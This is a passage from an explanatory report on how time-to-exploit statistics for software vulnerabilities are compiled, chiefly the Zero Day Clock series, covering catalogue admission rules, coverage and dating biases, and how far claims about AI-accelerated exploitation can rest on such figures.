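# How Reliable Are Time-to-Exploit Statistics, and What Can AI Risk Claims Rest on Them?

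## What time-to-exploit measures and how the figure is made

Time-to-exploit (TTE) is the time between a software flaw becoming public and someone first using it in an attack or publishing a way to do so. Security companies and researchers usually report it as one number per year. In one widely repeated series, TTE falls from 771 days for flaws assigned identifiers in 2018 to zero for those assigned them in 2025. The series comes from the Zero Day Clock, a website that Sergej Epp, chief information security officer at the security company Sysdig, launched in early 2026. Defenders read such figures as the time they have to fix their systems before attacks begin.

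### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to permit, such as running commands on a company's server. A patch is a change to the software that removes the mistake, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Exploit publication is the release of that code, and exploitation is the use of the vulnerability in a real attack. Exploits are often written by people other than the attackers, and many researchers publish exploit code to prove that a vulnerability is real and never attack anyone.

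Most publicly known flaws in statistics have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, such as CVE-2022-40684, a flaw in Fortinet's network security software. The CVE Program authorises vendors and other organisations to issue these identifiers and publish a short record for each. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology then lists the records, each with a publication date, in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

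A much smaller set of flaws also appears in a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, has kept one since November 2021. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about exploits, keeps a larger one.

In an orderly disclosure, a researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the vendor, which releases a patch and an advisory at about the same time as the CVE record comes out. Attackers can then use the patch to find the flaw. In 2004 Thomas Dullien, better known as Halvar Flake, built BinDiff, a tool that compares a program before and after a fix to show what the fix removed. Next, someone publishes exploit code, the same person or another attacks, and a catalogue lists the flaw. Organisations install the patch, sometimes long afterwards. With Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library used by hundreds of millions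 of systems, attacks began within hours of disclosure in December 2021 and patching took months, according to *The Collapse*, Zero Day Clock's history of the problem.

Other flaws go through these events in a different order. If attackers find the flaw first, exploitation comes before the patch and the CVE record, and the vendor may learn of the problem only from the attack. People loosely call this a zero-day, though definitions differ over which event the attack has to precede. Exploit code can also come out before the official advisory. *The Collapse* reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks found this for 80% of public exploits, by 23 days on average. A vendor may publish a record before it has a patch, or fix a flaw quietly and publish the record months later. For the great majority of flaws, no event is recorded after the CVE record.

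### From database entries to a curve

Time-to-exploit is an end date minus a start date. The start can be the first public disclosure, the release of the patch or the publication of the CVE record. The end can be the first exploit code, the first observed attack or the day a catalogue listed the flaw. If an NVD record appears on 3 March and a catalogue lists the flaw on 10 March, time-to-exploit is seven days. If the catalogue had listed it on 1 March, the figure would be minus two days.

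The Zero Day Clock is a convenient case because Epp documents how to rebuild its numbers from public data. Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* and the notes in *The Signatories* describe a seven-step procedure.

1. Collect the flaws. The raw material is every NVD record whose CVE number starts with 2018 or a later year, about 235,000 of them.
2. Mark the exploited ones. Only flaws in CISA's or VulnCheck's catalogue stay in, which leaves some 3,500, or roughly 1.5%. Everything that follows describes that 1.5%.
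3. Pick two dates for each flaw. The start is the NVD publication date. The end is an "exploit signal", and the sources for it are uneven: VulnCheck's catalogue supplies 74% of these dates and CISA's 7%. The other 19% come from VulnCheck's collection of public exploit code, which stands in for older flaws where the catalogues have no usable date. For about one flaw in five, then, the clock stops when code appears and not when an attack does.
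4. Clean the results. Epp drops exploit dates before 2010, which are database defaults, and any interval below minus 180 days, which usually means that somebody issued the CVE number long after the fact. Same-day cases become exactly zero. (The catalogues store dates without a time of day, which a computer reads as midnight, so a flaw published at 3 p.m. and listed the same day would otherwise come out at minus 0.6 days.)
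5. Group by year. Each flaw goes to the year in its CVE number, and all flaws with the same year form a cohort.
6. Summarise each cohort by its median, its mean and the share of intervals at or below zero. The mean is a "10% trimmed" one: it leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of values.
7. Fit a curve through the yearly figures and extend it. The site's first method page gave the formula as TTE(year) = a · e^(−b · (year − 2018)), with a and b chosen to bring the curve as close as possible to the yearly medians. Here a is the height of the curve in 2018 and b the speed of decline; with b at about 0.7, the figure halves every year.

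The same data can give very different headline figures, all of them correct, depending on the summary chosen in the sixth step. For five flaws with intervals of −3, 0, 2, 40 and 900 days, the median is 2 days, the plain mean is about 188 days, and 40% count as zero-days in Epp's sense.

None of this is unique to Epp. VulnCheck publishes analysis code that subtracts the NVD publication date from the date the company added the flaw to its catalogue, and reports the percentage of flaws for which the result is zero or less.

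### The Zero Day Clock's series

Run on the data of early 2026, the procedure gave these results.

| Year in CVE number | Flaws | Exploit signal on or before publication day | Median (days) | Trimmed mean (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 19% | 771 | 830 |
| 2019 | 295 | 22% | 485 | 613 |
| 2020 | 359 | 23% | 231 | 487 |
| 2021 | 486 | 31% | 68 | 304 |
| 2022 | 450 | 34% | 68 | 263 |
| 2023 | 505 | 42% | 5.3 | 127 |
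| 2024 | 620 | 48% | 0.5 | 53 |
| 2025 | 483 | 54% | 0.0 | 21 |
| 2026 | 44 | 68% | 0.0 | 2.4 |

The last row, the most quotable one, is based on 44 flaws. Those flaws had been public for a few months at most, while a slow exploit for a 2018 flaw had eight years to surface. That difference alone lowers the figures in the later rows, and Epp lists it as a limitation.

The figures also vary somewhat across the site. *The Collapse* gives a 2021 median of 84 days where the table has 68, and a 2024 median of 4 hours where the table has half a day. It also describes the majority of flaws exploited in 2025 as weaponised "before they were even publicly disclosed", but the table's 54% includes flaws whose disclosure and exploitation dates are the same. The site reports that an independent audit agent reproduced its results without discrepancy. This is some reassurance, but such an audit checks the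 arithmetic, and mistakes are more likely elsewhere.

"This is not a trend that stabilizes", Epp's *The Collapse* concludes. "It is a collapse." Its projections come from the fitted curve. As reported by the newsletter Resilient Cyber, they show time-to-exploit falling below one year around 2021, one month around 2025 and one week in 2026, then one day and one hour before the end of 2026 and one minute in 2028. These milestones fit the trimmed mean in the table. The median had already dropped below a week with the 2023 cohort.

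The interval being measured also changed. The first method page described the gap between disclosure and the "first working exploit", and took end dates from four sources, including the creation dates of GitHub pages with proof-of-concept code (code that demonstrates a flaw without necessarily being fit for an attack). Later versions require a catalogue listing and describe the gap to confirmed exploitation. For a while the site gave both definitions. In *Zero Day Clock*, a blog post of 12 March, Jericho (2026) found that the interval ended at "confirmed exploitation" on the front page, but when an exploit "becomes available" on the signatories page. Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial vulnerability database that competes with the Clock's sources, and so has a stake, but both definitions were public. Jericho welcomed the project but judged that its chart showed "more of a data skew than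 anything else", adding that this was nearly impossible to prove without the raw data.

### Who signed it and who repeated it

Jericho's was a minority view. The signatories include the security writer Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins of Google, DEF CON founder Jeff Moss, CrowdStrike chief executive George Kurtz, and security chiefs from firms such as Munich Re and Zeiss. Many of the others sell security products. One of them, Patrick Garrity, works at VulnCheck, the source of most of the Clock's end dates. The signatories backed a call to action with ten demands, all of which a person could support without having examined any of the Clock's intervals. The demands include legal liability for software vendors, memory-safe programming languages for new critical infrastructure, and rules that do not slow defenders down.

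Other outlets and companies repeated the site's figures, sometimes with small changes. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* attributed the fall in the mean to AI and gave 2027 as the year it would reach one hour. In September 2026 the investment firm a16z published a chart that projected one minute during 2027, a year earlier than the Clock had previously projected. The security vendor Strike repeated the figure but added that it was disputed and that the Clock had since revised its method. KnowBe4's *Great Patching Lessons To Learn From The Zero Day Clock* used the series to advise customers. By the summer the vendor StackHawk was telling readers that exploitation now precedes the advisory on average, and the trade outlet IT Brief reported that the mean had gone negative for the first time since 2018.

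By September 2026, the site's presentation had become more careful. Its front page opened with counts of CVE records and catalogue listings, and dated each listing by "when a catalogue first listed it, not when exploitation began". The same caveat applies to most of the end dates behind the original curve.

### Why the number matters

Governments now set patching deadlines on the assumption that time-to-exploit is shrinking. On 10 June 2026 CISA issued a directive that orders US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* lists the four conditions for this deadline: the affected system faces the public internet, attackers can fully automate the exploit, success gives them control of the system, and there is evidence of real attacks. At one large agency that CISA examined,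 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

CISA's (2026) announcement of the directive does not cite the Clock, but it shares a milder version of the premise, that AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react". Three days is a demanding target, since organisations took a median of 43 days to fix a catalogued flaw completely, according to figures CISA officials quoted from Verizon's annual breach report. If the window really is near zero, even three days is too long for many flaws. But if much of the decline comes from how people compile the data, agencies may be working to a deadline that only a few flaws require.

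*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses the Clock's July 2026 data, by then covering 3,549 flaws, as evidence against the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security duties for makers of digital products. It argues that the Act presupposes manufacturers can ship updates faster than attackers can exploit flaws, and that a median time-to-exploit of zero leaves no time for a scheduled update to arrive before an attack. It grants that the median is exactly zero partly because dates are recorded by the day, and that the dataset does not prove AI caused the change. But it holds that the data do prove the collapse "is real".

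*The Collapse* places AI results beside the recent yearly medians on its timeline, which suggests that AI caused the decline. The 2024 entry, for example, pairs a median of four hours with Daniel Kang's experiment in which the language model GPT-4, given descriptions of known flaws, exploited 87% of them at $8.80 each. The page includes no test of whether AI caused the decline, and the steepest drop in days, from 771 to 68, was for flaws numbered between 2018 and 2021, before such models could exploit flaws this way. The argument still has practical consequences. The SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, helped produce a briefing on AI-driven exploitation over a single weekend in April, and more than 250 chief information security officers reviewed it.

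Each of the seven steps leaves something to check before anyone relies on the result. Who decides which flaws enter a catalogue, and did that change between 2018 and 2026? How far is the listing date from the first attack? Would the zero-day share hold up under a different reference event? How much of the fall from 771 days remains once every cohort has the same number of days for an exploit to appear? Can a curve through nine yearly points support a projection of one minute in 2028? If some acceleration remains, did AI cause it, and what would a risk claim have to show before it could rest on a figure like this one?

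## Which vulnerabilities get into the databases

Attackers can use a flaw for years without it entering a time-to-exploit series. It enters only if an organisation gives it a CVE identifier, someone notices an attack and connects it with that flaw, and the people who run a catalogue decide that the case fits their rules.

The number of entries a catalogue gains for one year's flaws is therefore

recorded = N × p(identifier) × p(noticed) × p(accepted)

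where N is the number of flaws that attackers really exploited, and each probability applies to the flaws that got through the stage before. If attackers exploit 1,000 flaws, 90% of them have identifiers, defenders notice attacks on 20% of those, and the catalogue accepts 80% of the noticed cases, the result is 144 entries. But 500 exploited flaws and a 40% chance of being noticed also give 144. Nobody knows N, so a count alone cannot separate the two cases. (Mistaken entries, for flaws that nobody exploited, come on top.)

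### Admission rules

CISA's analysts decide what enters the US catalogue. *BOD 22-01*, the CISA directive that created the catalogue in November 2021, required federal civilian agencies to fix every flaw in it. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for entry: a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear remedy, such as a patch or the removal of a product that its maker no longer updates. Failed attempts count as exploitation, and so do attacks on honeypots, which are decoy machines that record what attackers do to them. Scanning for vulnerable machines and publishing proof-of-concept code do not count.

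Tod Beardsley, who used to head the KEV section at CISA, writes in a paper for the security company runZero that a flaw must also matter to US federal civilian interests, which CISA reads broadly to include critical infrastructure and some allied governments. The remedy condition can keep out even serious flaws. A Windows flaw known as BlackLotus (CVE-2022-21894) was still missing in early 2026 because it had no straightforward fix, and CISA could not realistically tell agencies to stop using Windows. Beardsley calls every listed flaw "a million-dollar bug" because a listing sets more than 100 agencies to work, so CISA has good reason to be careful about what it lists.

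Outsiders can check only part of the evidence behind KEV listings. CISA told SecurityWeek that attackers have used every flaw on the list, although some have no public report of an attack, and Beardsley writes that confidential government reporting occasionally contributes to a decision. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade outlet, the June 2026 directive revoked the 2021 one, so a listing no longer sets a patching deadline by itself. That could make CISA more willing to list doubtful cases. The list grew by 126 flaws between mid-March and late August 2026 and by another 68 by 1 October. A lower standard for listing and an increase in attacks would explain this growth equally well.

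VulnCheck's catalogue is much broader. Its *Coverage Criteria* admit any flaw that someone has publicly reported as exploited or that the company's own sensors have detected under attack, even if the flaw has no patch and no connection with the US government. If a flaw has no CVE identifier, VulnCheck asks the vendor for one or assigns one itself, so a missing identifier seldom keeps a flaw out. Software compiles the list, and in May 2025 VulnCheck described the checks on it as a mix of human analysis and automated block lists.

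A looser rule has advantages. In *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) Thoughts*, Jericho (2024) pointed out that CISA's standard of evidence takes time to meet, so its list lags behind some mass attacks. If sensors around the world receive the same exploit code, attackers are plainly trying to use the flaw, whether or not anyone has found a victim. (CISA's written criteria now count such attempts too.)

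It also lets in more errors. In the second part of the same essay, Jericho traced how CVE-2018-1000600 got into one KEV list. The list cited a blog post by the security company F5 about scanning for a different flaw, with more than 100 CVE numbers in its footnotes. The post's author told Jericho that these were all the flaws F5 had seen attackers scan for, and that some of the traffic was only reconnaissance. Most likely a program had collected the footnotes, or a person had misread them. Jericho later audited part of VulnCheck's catalogue and found many dozens of entries that did not belong there. Jericho reported them to the company, so some may have been removed.

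VulnDB, sold by the threat intelligence company Flashpoint, has the largest of these catalogues. Its analysts read advisories, researchers' blogs and attack reports, and they do not require a CVE identifier. They also go back to old incidents that are more of historical interest than of use to defenders, and Jericho, who works on VulnDB, admits to enjoying it when the total goes up. In March 2026 it held 6,810 exploited flaws, over 800 of them without a CVE identifier. Because CISA's list and the Clock's series include only flaws with a CVE identifier, about 12% of the exploited flaws that analysts know of can never enter either one.

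ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the European Union Vulnerability Database (EUVD), which opened in 2025. It also publishes a short list of its own, based on reports from national incident response teams in the EU. But ENISA's *Consult the European Vulnerability Database to enhance your digital security* explains that the EUVD automatically imports CISA's catalogue, which accounts for nearly all of the exploited flaws there. Ruohonen's *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database* (2026) found 1,510 exploited flaws in the EUVD and 1,291 that European authorities had coordinated, with no flaw in both groups. It also found little documentation of how vendors decide that a flaw is under active exploitation.

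The Shadowserver Foundation gets its list from honeypots. *New Dashboard Attack Statistics Enhancements* (2023) describes a network of thousands of sensors worldwide. Shadowserver records incoming traffic as an attack on a particular CVE only if it matches an existing detection rule. According to its *Exploited vulnerabilities* page, the data cover only web-based attacks on servers, and new rules do not apply to past traffic. Attacks that took place before a rule was written are therefore missing from the data.

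Two other sources collect exploit code and do not record attacks. OffSec, a security training company, maintains the Exploit Database (Exploit-DB), an archive of public exploits and proofs of concept from direct submissions, mailing lists and other public sources. Staff verify submissions and test them in a lab when they can, so an entry is good evidence that an exploit exists. VulnCheck XDB is a similar collection that supplies some of the Zero Day Clock's older dates. *Certifying Ghosts* notes that earlier snapshots of the Clock relied more on Exploit-DB and on Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits.

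Jericho compared the main catalogues in March 2026. GCVE's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs* page, run by Luxembourg's incident response centre CIRCL, has some newer counts for 1 October.

| Catalogue | Who decides | What a flaw needs | Exploited flaws listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA KEV | CISA analysts | CVE identifier, evidence of exploitation or attempts, a remedy, federal relevance | 1,536 (March); 1,730 (October) |
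| VulnCheck KEV | Software, with human checks | Any public report of exploitation, or a hit on VulnCheck's sensors | 4,621 (March) |
| VulnDB | Flashpoint analysts | Evidence of exploitation; no CVE identifier needed | 6,810 (March) |
| EUVD | CISA for almost all; ENISA for the rest | As for CISA, or a report from an EU response team | 1,547 (March); 62 in ENISA's own list (October) |
| Shadowserver | Authors of the detection rules | Web-based attack on a honeypot that matches a rule | 1,307 (October) |

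Still broader definitions of exploitation give much larger numbers. Empirical Security's *The KEV Paradox* reports exploitation activity against more than 17,000 flaws at a time when CISA listed 1,477, so CISA's list could cover at most 8.7% of them. The company has a commercial interest in this gap because it sells a way to prioritise the flaws CISA doesn't list. Sensor activity is also weaker evidence than a confirmed break-in.

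Percentages vary even more because the denominator also changes. Jericho's 2024 essay collects published shares of flaws that attackers exploit. Qualys counted 204 exploited flaws out of 22,254 in roughly the first half of 2024, or 0.9%. Jay Jacobs and colleagues counted 12,243 out of 192,035 between 2016 and 2022, or 6.4%. Rapid7's 56% refers to 28 flaws covered in its own report. None of these figures is wrong, but plotting them as a trend over time would teach us nothing about attackers.

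### When defenders notice more

Some kinds of flaws are much more likely to be noticed than others. In September 2026 the front page of the Zero Day Clock reported that honeypots had detected attacks on a quarter of the flaws on CISA's KEV list. The share was 45% for network devices, 2% for operating systems and zero for Apple products. A honeypot is a server left on the internet to be attacked, so it catches attacks that need nothing from the victim. An attack on a browser flaw needs someone to open a malicious page, and a flaw that gives an intruder more rights on a machine is only useful to an intruder who is already inside. Beardsley found that only 483 of the 1,488 flaws on the KEV list in January 2026 gave an attacker immediate control from outside. The other thousand or so are hard to detect with honeypots, however often attackers use them.

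If coverage of one kind of flaw improves, the statistics change even though attackers do nothing new. Suppose attackers exploit 200 flaws every year, 100 in mass attacks on servers two days after publication and 100 in targeted break-ins after 200 days. In an early year, defenders notice 20% of the mass-attacked flaws and 40% of the targeted ones. The catalogue gains 20 + 40 = 60 entries, and the median time-to-exploit is 200 days. Some years later, with many more honeypots, defenders notice 80% of the mass-attacked flaws and still 40% of the targeted ones. The catalogue gains 80 + 40 = 120 entries, and the median is two days. Recorded exploitation has doubled and the median time-to-exploit has fallen by 99%, although the attacks were the same in both years.

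Coverage of exploited flaws has improved since 2018. Neither CISA's nor VulnCheck's catalogue existed then, and Jericho recalls that almost nobody tracked exploitation flaw by flaw. Makers of intrusion detection systems had long ago switched from signatures for single CVEs to generic ones that catch whole families of attacks, which left over 15 years of attack data that analysts would have to match to CVE numbers by hand. A list that started in late 2021 was likely to include a 2018 flaw that attackers were still using in 2022, but unlikely to include one they had dropped after a month. The 273 flaws in the Clock's 2018 cohort therefore probably lean towards those that attackers used for a long time, whereas sensors were already running when the 2025 flaws came out.

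The catalogues' recent growth is also uneven. By the Clock's count, listings of flaws in web publishing software and plugins rose from 6.1 a month in 2021 to 25.8 in 2026, while those for operating systems rose only from 6.9 to 7.3. Attackers may well have turned to plugins, but the same increase would appear if more companies had started watching for attacks on them, which anyone can do with a cheap sensor.

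The law is also about to change how likely an exploited vulnerability is to be noticed. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. ENISA's own list grew from 34 entries in late August to 62 on 1 October. The law may not have caused that rise, because the list is short enough that it could be chance, and the mandatory reports go to a separate platform. If those reports reach the public catalogues, however, the counts for 2027 will rise for a reason unrelated to what attackers do.

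Coverage can also get worse. *VDB Woes* (Jericho, 2026) describes analysts who work from incomplete and faulty advisories and whose workload grows every year. If disclosures increase faster than staff, analysts miss more exploited flaws and a catalogue understates growth. The bias can therefore go in either direction, and anyone who compares two periods has to ask what changed in between. A researcher can partly correct for this by leaving out flaws published before November 2021, as GCVE does when it measures how fast catalogues react, or by keeping the same sources for every year and comparing only flaws of the same kind. These corrections remove the effect of the launch of CISA's catalogue and most of the effect of the changing mix of flaws, but not the effect of a gradual increase in the number of sensors behind a single catalogue. For VulnCheck, whose listings supply most of the Clock's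 end dates, that may be the larger effect.

### What overlapping lists can show

*Certifying Ghosts*, by Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, repeats the time-to-exploit calculation on the EUVD, but 1,628 of the 1,632 exploited flaws in that data are also in CISA's list. Any kind of attack that CISA's analysts overlooked would therefore be missing from the European data too. Mayoral-Vilches at first called the EUVD data a "wholly separate corpus", but withdrew the description after a comparison of the entries showed the overlap, and now claims only that the trend holds under a different dating rule.

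Copying of this sort is common. On 1 October, the five catalogues with entries on GCVE's page listed 3,147 different flaws in 5,939 entries, and 2,390 of the flaws appeared in more than one catalogue. The catalogues gave the same listing day for 49% of these shared flaws, often because one had copied the date from another. GCVE also records the type of evidence for each entry. For 58% of the flaws, the only evidence is reports that a catalogue relayed from a vendor, response team or researcher. Another 10% have only first-hand observations, such as honeypot traffic, and 31% have both.

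A flaw in three catalogues may go back to one incident that one team saw. If a vendor tells CISA about an attack and CISA lists the flaw, the listing is itself a public report of exploitation, which is all VulnCheck's rule requires. Even for the 31% with both kinds of evidence, the two kinds may not be fully independent, since Shadowserver can recognise a flaw only after somebody has written a detection rule for it, and people tend to write rules for flaws that others have already reported.

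Overlap also matters for estimates of how many exploited flaws are missing from every list. Ecologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If list A has a entries, list B has b, and c are in both, the estimated total is

N ≈ a × b / c

If two lists of 1,000 and 800 exploited flaws had 400 in common, the estimated total would be 2,000, with 600 on neither list. This estimate assumes that being on one list does not affect a flaw's chance of being on the other, and that all flaws have about the same chance of being on a given list. Vulnerability catalogues violate both assumptions.

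When one catalogue copies entries from another, the overlap between them is too large and the estimated total is too small. For CISA and the EUVD, the formula multiplies CISA's total by 1,632/1,628, which implies that CISA's catalogue is missing about four flaws. But VulnCheck's catalogue was already about three times as long as CISA's in March.

Differences between kinds of flaws can make the estimate too low or too high. Suppose attackers have exploited 1,000 flaws, 500 in network devices and 500 in operating systems. Using the Clock's figures, a honeypot network catches 45% of the network device flaws and 2% of the operating system flaws, so it lists 235. A second, similar network catches 40% and 5%, and lists 225. About 90 flaws are on both lists, so the formula gives a little under 600. If the second list instead comes from incident responders, who visit hacked companies and catch 5%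 of the network device flaws and 40% of the operating system flaws, it also has 225 flaws. But only about 15 are on both lists, and the estimate rises to roughly 3,500. Estimating each kind of flaw separately and adding the results removes the error in this example. In practice, flaws of the same kind also differ in how many machines they affect and who uses those machines, so some of the error would remain.

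The real lists show a similar problem. Shadowserver had recorded 1,307 exploited flaws, and its honeypots had detected a quarter of the KEV list. Taken at face value, this implies a total of about 5,200 exploited flaws, but VulnDB's analysts had recorded some 6,000 with CVE identifiers half a year earlier. Unless a good many of VulnDB's entries are wrong, the estimate is too low. An estimate from overlap is at best a rough lower bound when the lists draw on the same reports, and it can't be relied on even as a lower bound when they look in different places.

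### The argument since 2013

Much of this criticism is older than any KEV catalogue. *Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013), a short paper for the Black Hat security conference, described how vulnerability statistics go wrong. Steve Christey worked at MITRE, which runs the CVE Program, and Brian Martin, who now writes as Jericho, helped to run a rival open database.

They distinguished four kinds of bias. Selection bias comes from which software researchers choose to examine and which sources a database's staff have time to follow. Publication bias comes from what people make public. Measurement bias covers errors in analysing a flaw, such as staff giving a vague report the worst possible severity score. Abstraction bias, their own term, comes from the choice of what counts as one flaw, so the same ten mistakes can get one identifier in one database and ten in another.

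Christey and Martin's examples show that a single researcher can change vulnerability counts. In August 2008, a researcher with a crude but effective method for finding symlink vulnerabilities, a type of file-handling flaw, caused a visible spike in their count. Another researcher, who had published many flaws in industrial control systems, stopped publishing them in order to sell the knowledge. Christey and Martin expected articles about the changing number of such flaws to leave this out. Their examples concern disclosed flaws, not attacks, but a KEV catalogue starts from the same records and so inherits these biases. It also has biases of its own, because it depends on who notices an attack.

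Martin has repeated the argument several times in 2026. *Miggo, KEV, and FUD; They Still Don't Get It*, published in March like the post on the Zero Day Clock, discusses a security company's claims about exploitation and describes what Martin calls CVE farming. People collect identifiers for flaws in hobby web software that developers copy and re-skin for one industry after another, with the same mistakes in each copy. VulnDB had counted 1,215 flaws in one such developer's projects. There is almost no chance that anyone will attack these flaws, so counting them lowers the share of flaws that attackers exploit. These posts all present one critic's view, and Martin's figures for VulnDB are hard for outsiders to verify, but the CVE records that the posts cite are public.

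The latest instalment, on abstraction (how databases divide flaws among identifiers), appeared in December. One CVE record from 2006 corresponds to 66 separate flaws in another database, while in 2018 CVE assigners gave three identifiers to flaws in the same function of the same product. A yearly median of time-to-exploit gives every identifier the same weight, so three near-duplicates that enter a catalogue on the same day together count three times as much as Log4Shell, despite its wide reach.

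## What the recorded dates stand for

Once a flaw is in a catalogue, its time-to-exploit depends on two dates. Defenders want to know how long after a flaw became public attackers first used it. The Zero Day Clock and similar series mostly measure the time from the publication of the CVE record to the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Two delays separate these intervals:

recorded interval = true interval + listing lag − publication lag

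The listing lag is the time from the first attack to the catalogue listing, and the publication lag is the time from public disclosure to the CVE record. Suppose a flaw becomes public on 1 March and attackers first use it on 11 March. A catalogue lists it on 26 March, and the CVE record comes out on 10 April. The true interval from disclosure to first attack is 10 days, the listing lag is 15 days and the publication lag is 40 days. The recorded interval, from CVE record to catalogue listing, is therefore 10 + 15 − 40 = −15 days. This makes the attack appear to precede disclosure by 15 days, although defenders had 10 days' warning.

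Because the lags have opposite signs, they can also cancel out, so a plausible interval is no evidence that either date is right.

### When a flaw becomes public

"Disclosure" can mean the first public description of a flaw, the vendor's advisory, the patch or the CVE record. The choice hardly matters in an orderly disclosure, where all four come out at about the same time, but it matters a great deal in other cases. *Cleaning the NVD* (2020) points out that the NVD date is only the day an entry was added to the database. CVE-2011-0700, a flaw in the publishing software WordPress, has an NVD date of 14 March 2011, but a public advisory described it on 7 February.

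With open-source software the gap can be much longer, because the fix itself is public. Developers fixed CVE-2018-10757 in April 2015, but its CVE record came out in May 2018. For three years, anyone who read the project's code changes could have found the flaw. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) found delays in NVD disclosure for 46% of the long-lived flaws it studied, in one case because of confusion about how to report the flaw. Jericho gives an extreme example, a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that became public in 1983 but has the number CVE-1999-0145. The CVE record format has an optional field for the date of public disclosure.

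Dates can also get out of order because people reserve CVE numbers in advance. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) documents that MITRE reserved the number for Log4Shell on 4 December 2021 and that the record stayed blank until 10 December. *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (2017) describes a flaw whose number was reserved on 7 June 2015. Exploit code citing that number appeared in the Exploit Database on 12 June, five days before the NVD published the entry on 17 June. A researcher who reserves a number, publishes a proof of concept and then completes the record would produce the same sequence of dates.

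The dates in such mix-ups can be months apart. According to *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020), the median time from assigning a CVE number to publishing the record was 51 days, and a quarter of records took more than 160 days. Many of these flaws were presumably still secret for most of that time, so 51 days is not an estimate of the publication lag.

The best evidence of how much the starting point matters is a study from around 2020 by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, covering 11,079 public exploits with CVE numbers. Its widely repeated result is that 80% of the exploits came out before the CVE record, by 23 days on average. Only 14% came out before the patch, and the average exploit appeared 37 days after it. So about two thirds of the exploits look early only because the CVE record came later than the patch. (*Vulnerability Forecasting* repeats the finding as 80% of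 all CVEs having a public exploit, which is a far larger claim.) The study covers exploit code, not attacks, but a late CVE record distorts the timing of both in the same way.

Researchers can correct the start date by looking for earlier traces of the flaw. *Cleaning the NVD* extracted some 591,000 links from NVD entries, used a separate program for each website to read the publication dates, and took the earliest date found for each flaw. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) did much the same with a collection of write-ups. For the 67% of its flaws that also appeared in two earlier datasets, the median difference from the earlier estimates was zero days, although its dates were 8.5 days earlier on average. Typical flaws therefore need little correction, but a minority need a large one. That minority matters most when counting flaws exploited "before disclosure", because moving the disclosure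 date by a few weeks can change whether a flaw is counted.

The Zero Day Clock's cut-off at minus 180 days is only a crude safeguard against late records. ZeroDayClock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* puts real zero-day campaigns at 30 to 90 days before publication, and a CVE record published two months late can put an ordinary flaw in the same range, so the cut-off doesn't separate the two.

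### When exploitation begins

An attack on a new flaw can have up to three dates: the day it happened, the day somebody first noticed an attack, and the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Defenders can notice an attack only after it has begun, and a catalogue can list the flaw only after somebody has noticed an attack. The listing date is therefore an upper bound on when exploitation began. If a catalogue listed a flaw on 26 March, exploitation began no later than that day, but it could have begun that morning or three years earlier.

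The first attack on a flaw may come before or after exploit code is published, or may never come. Attackers may copy published code, or a researcher may publish code after seeing attacks. A series that uses exploit publication dates for some flaws and catalogue listing dates for others, as the Clock does, mixes dates that can be too early with dates that, if wrong, can only be too late.

The listing lag varies by flaw. *TIBlender* (2026), named after a system that collects early warnings from social media, reports eight flaws from spring 2026 for which the system had evidence of exploitation before CISA listed them. The lead ranged from 0.4 to 13.4 days and was under two days for five of the eight. These are only the cases in which the system was ahead of CISA, so they are weak evidence about the average lag. For older flaws the lag can be years. CISA listed CVE-2018-8440 on 28 March 2022,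 according to the record that CIRCL mirrors, so dating exploitation by the listing gives a time-to-exploit of more than three years, even if attackers exploited the flaw in 2018.

Chart titles often don't make clear which dates the charts use. VulnCheck's *Exploitation Timelines* has a series of charts titled "Time from CVE Disclosure to Known Exploitation" that measure the time from the NVD date to the listing date. The page's introduction also mentions the date when evidence of exploitation first became public, but the charts do not use it.

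*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a November study of whether advanced AI helps defenders, does use it. Its date of first exploitation is the earliest of CISA's listing, VulnCheck's listing and VulnCheck's first reported evidence. This is a better end date, but the interval still starts when the CVE record is published, and a flaw counts as a zero-day if exploitation falls on or before that day. Improving only one end can make the result worse. If VulnCheck had a report of exploitation from 13 March in the example above, the recorded interval would move from minus 15 days to minus 28, further from the true value of plus 10, because the listing lag had offset part of the publication lag.

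Under the same formula, recorded time-to-exploit can trend downward without any change in the attacks. If catalogues cut their lag in listing flaws from 100 days to five, for example, the recorded figure falls by 95 days.

### Tracing 3,758 flaws to their records

The most detailed examination of these dates comes from CIRCL, the Luxembourg response centre that runs GCVE. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) set out to measure how long attackers exploit flaws before a fix exists. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy used CIRCL's open-source software, Vulnerability-Lookup, which combines CVE records, vendors' advisories, several KEV catalogues and "sightings", which are individual reports of an exploit, an attack or a patch. On 3 November 2026 they found 3,758 identifiers with evidence of exploitation, nearly all of them CVE numbers. They did not use VulnCheck's catalogue, so their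 percentages do not apply directly to the Zero Day Clock.

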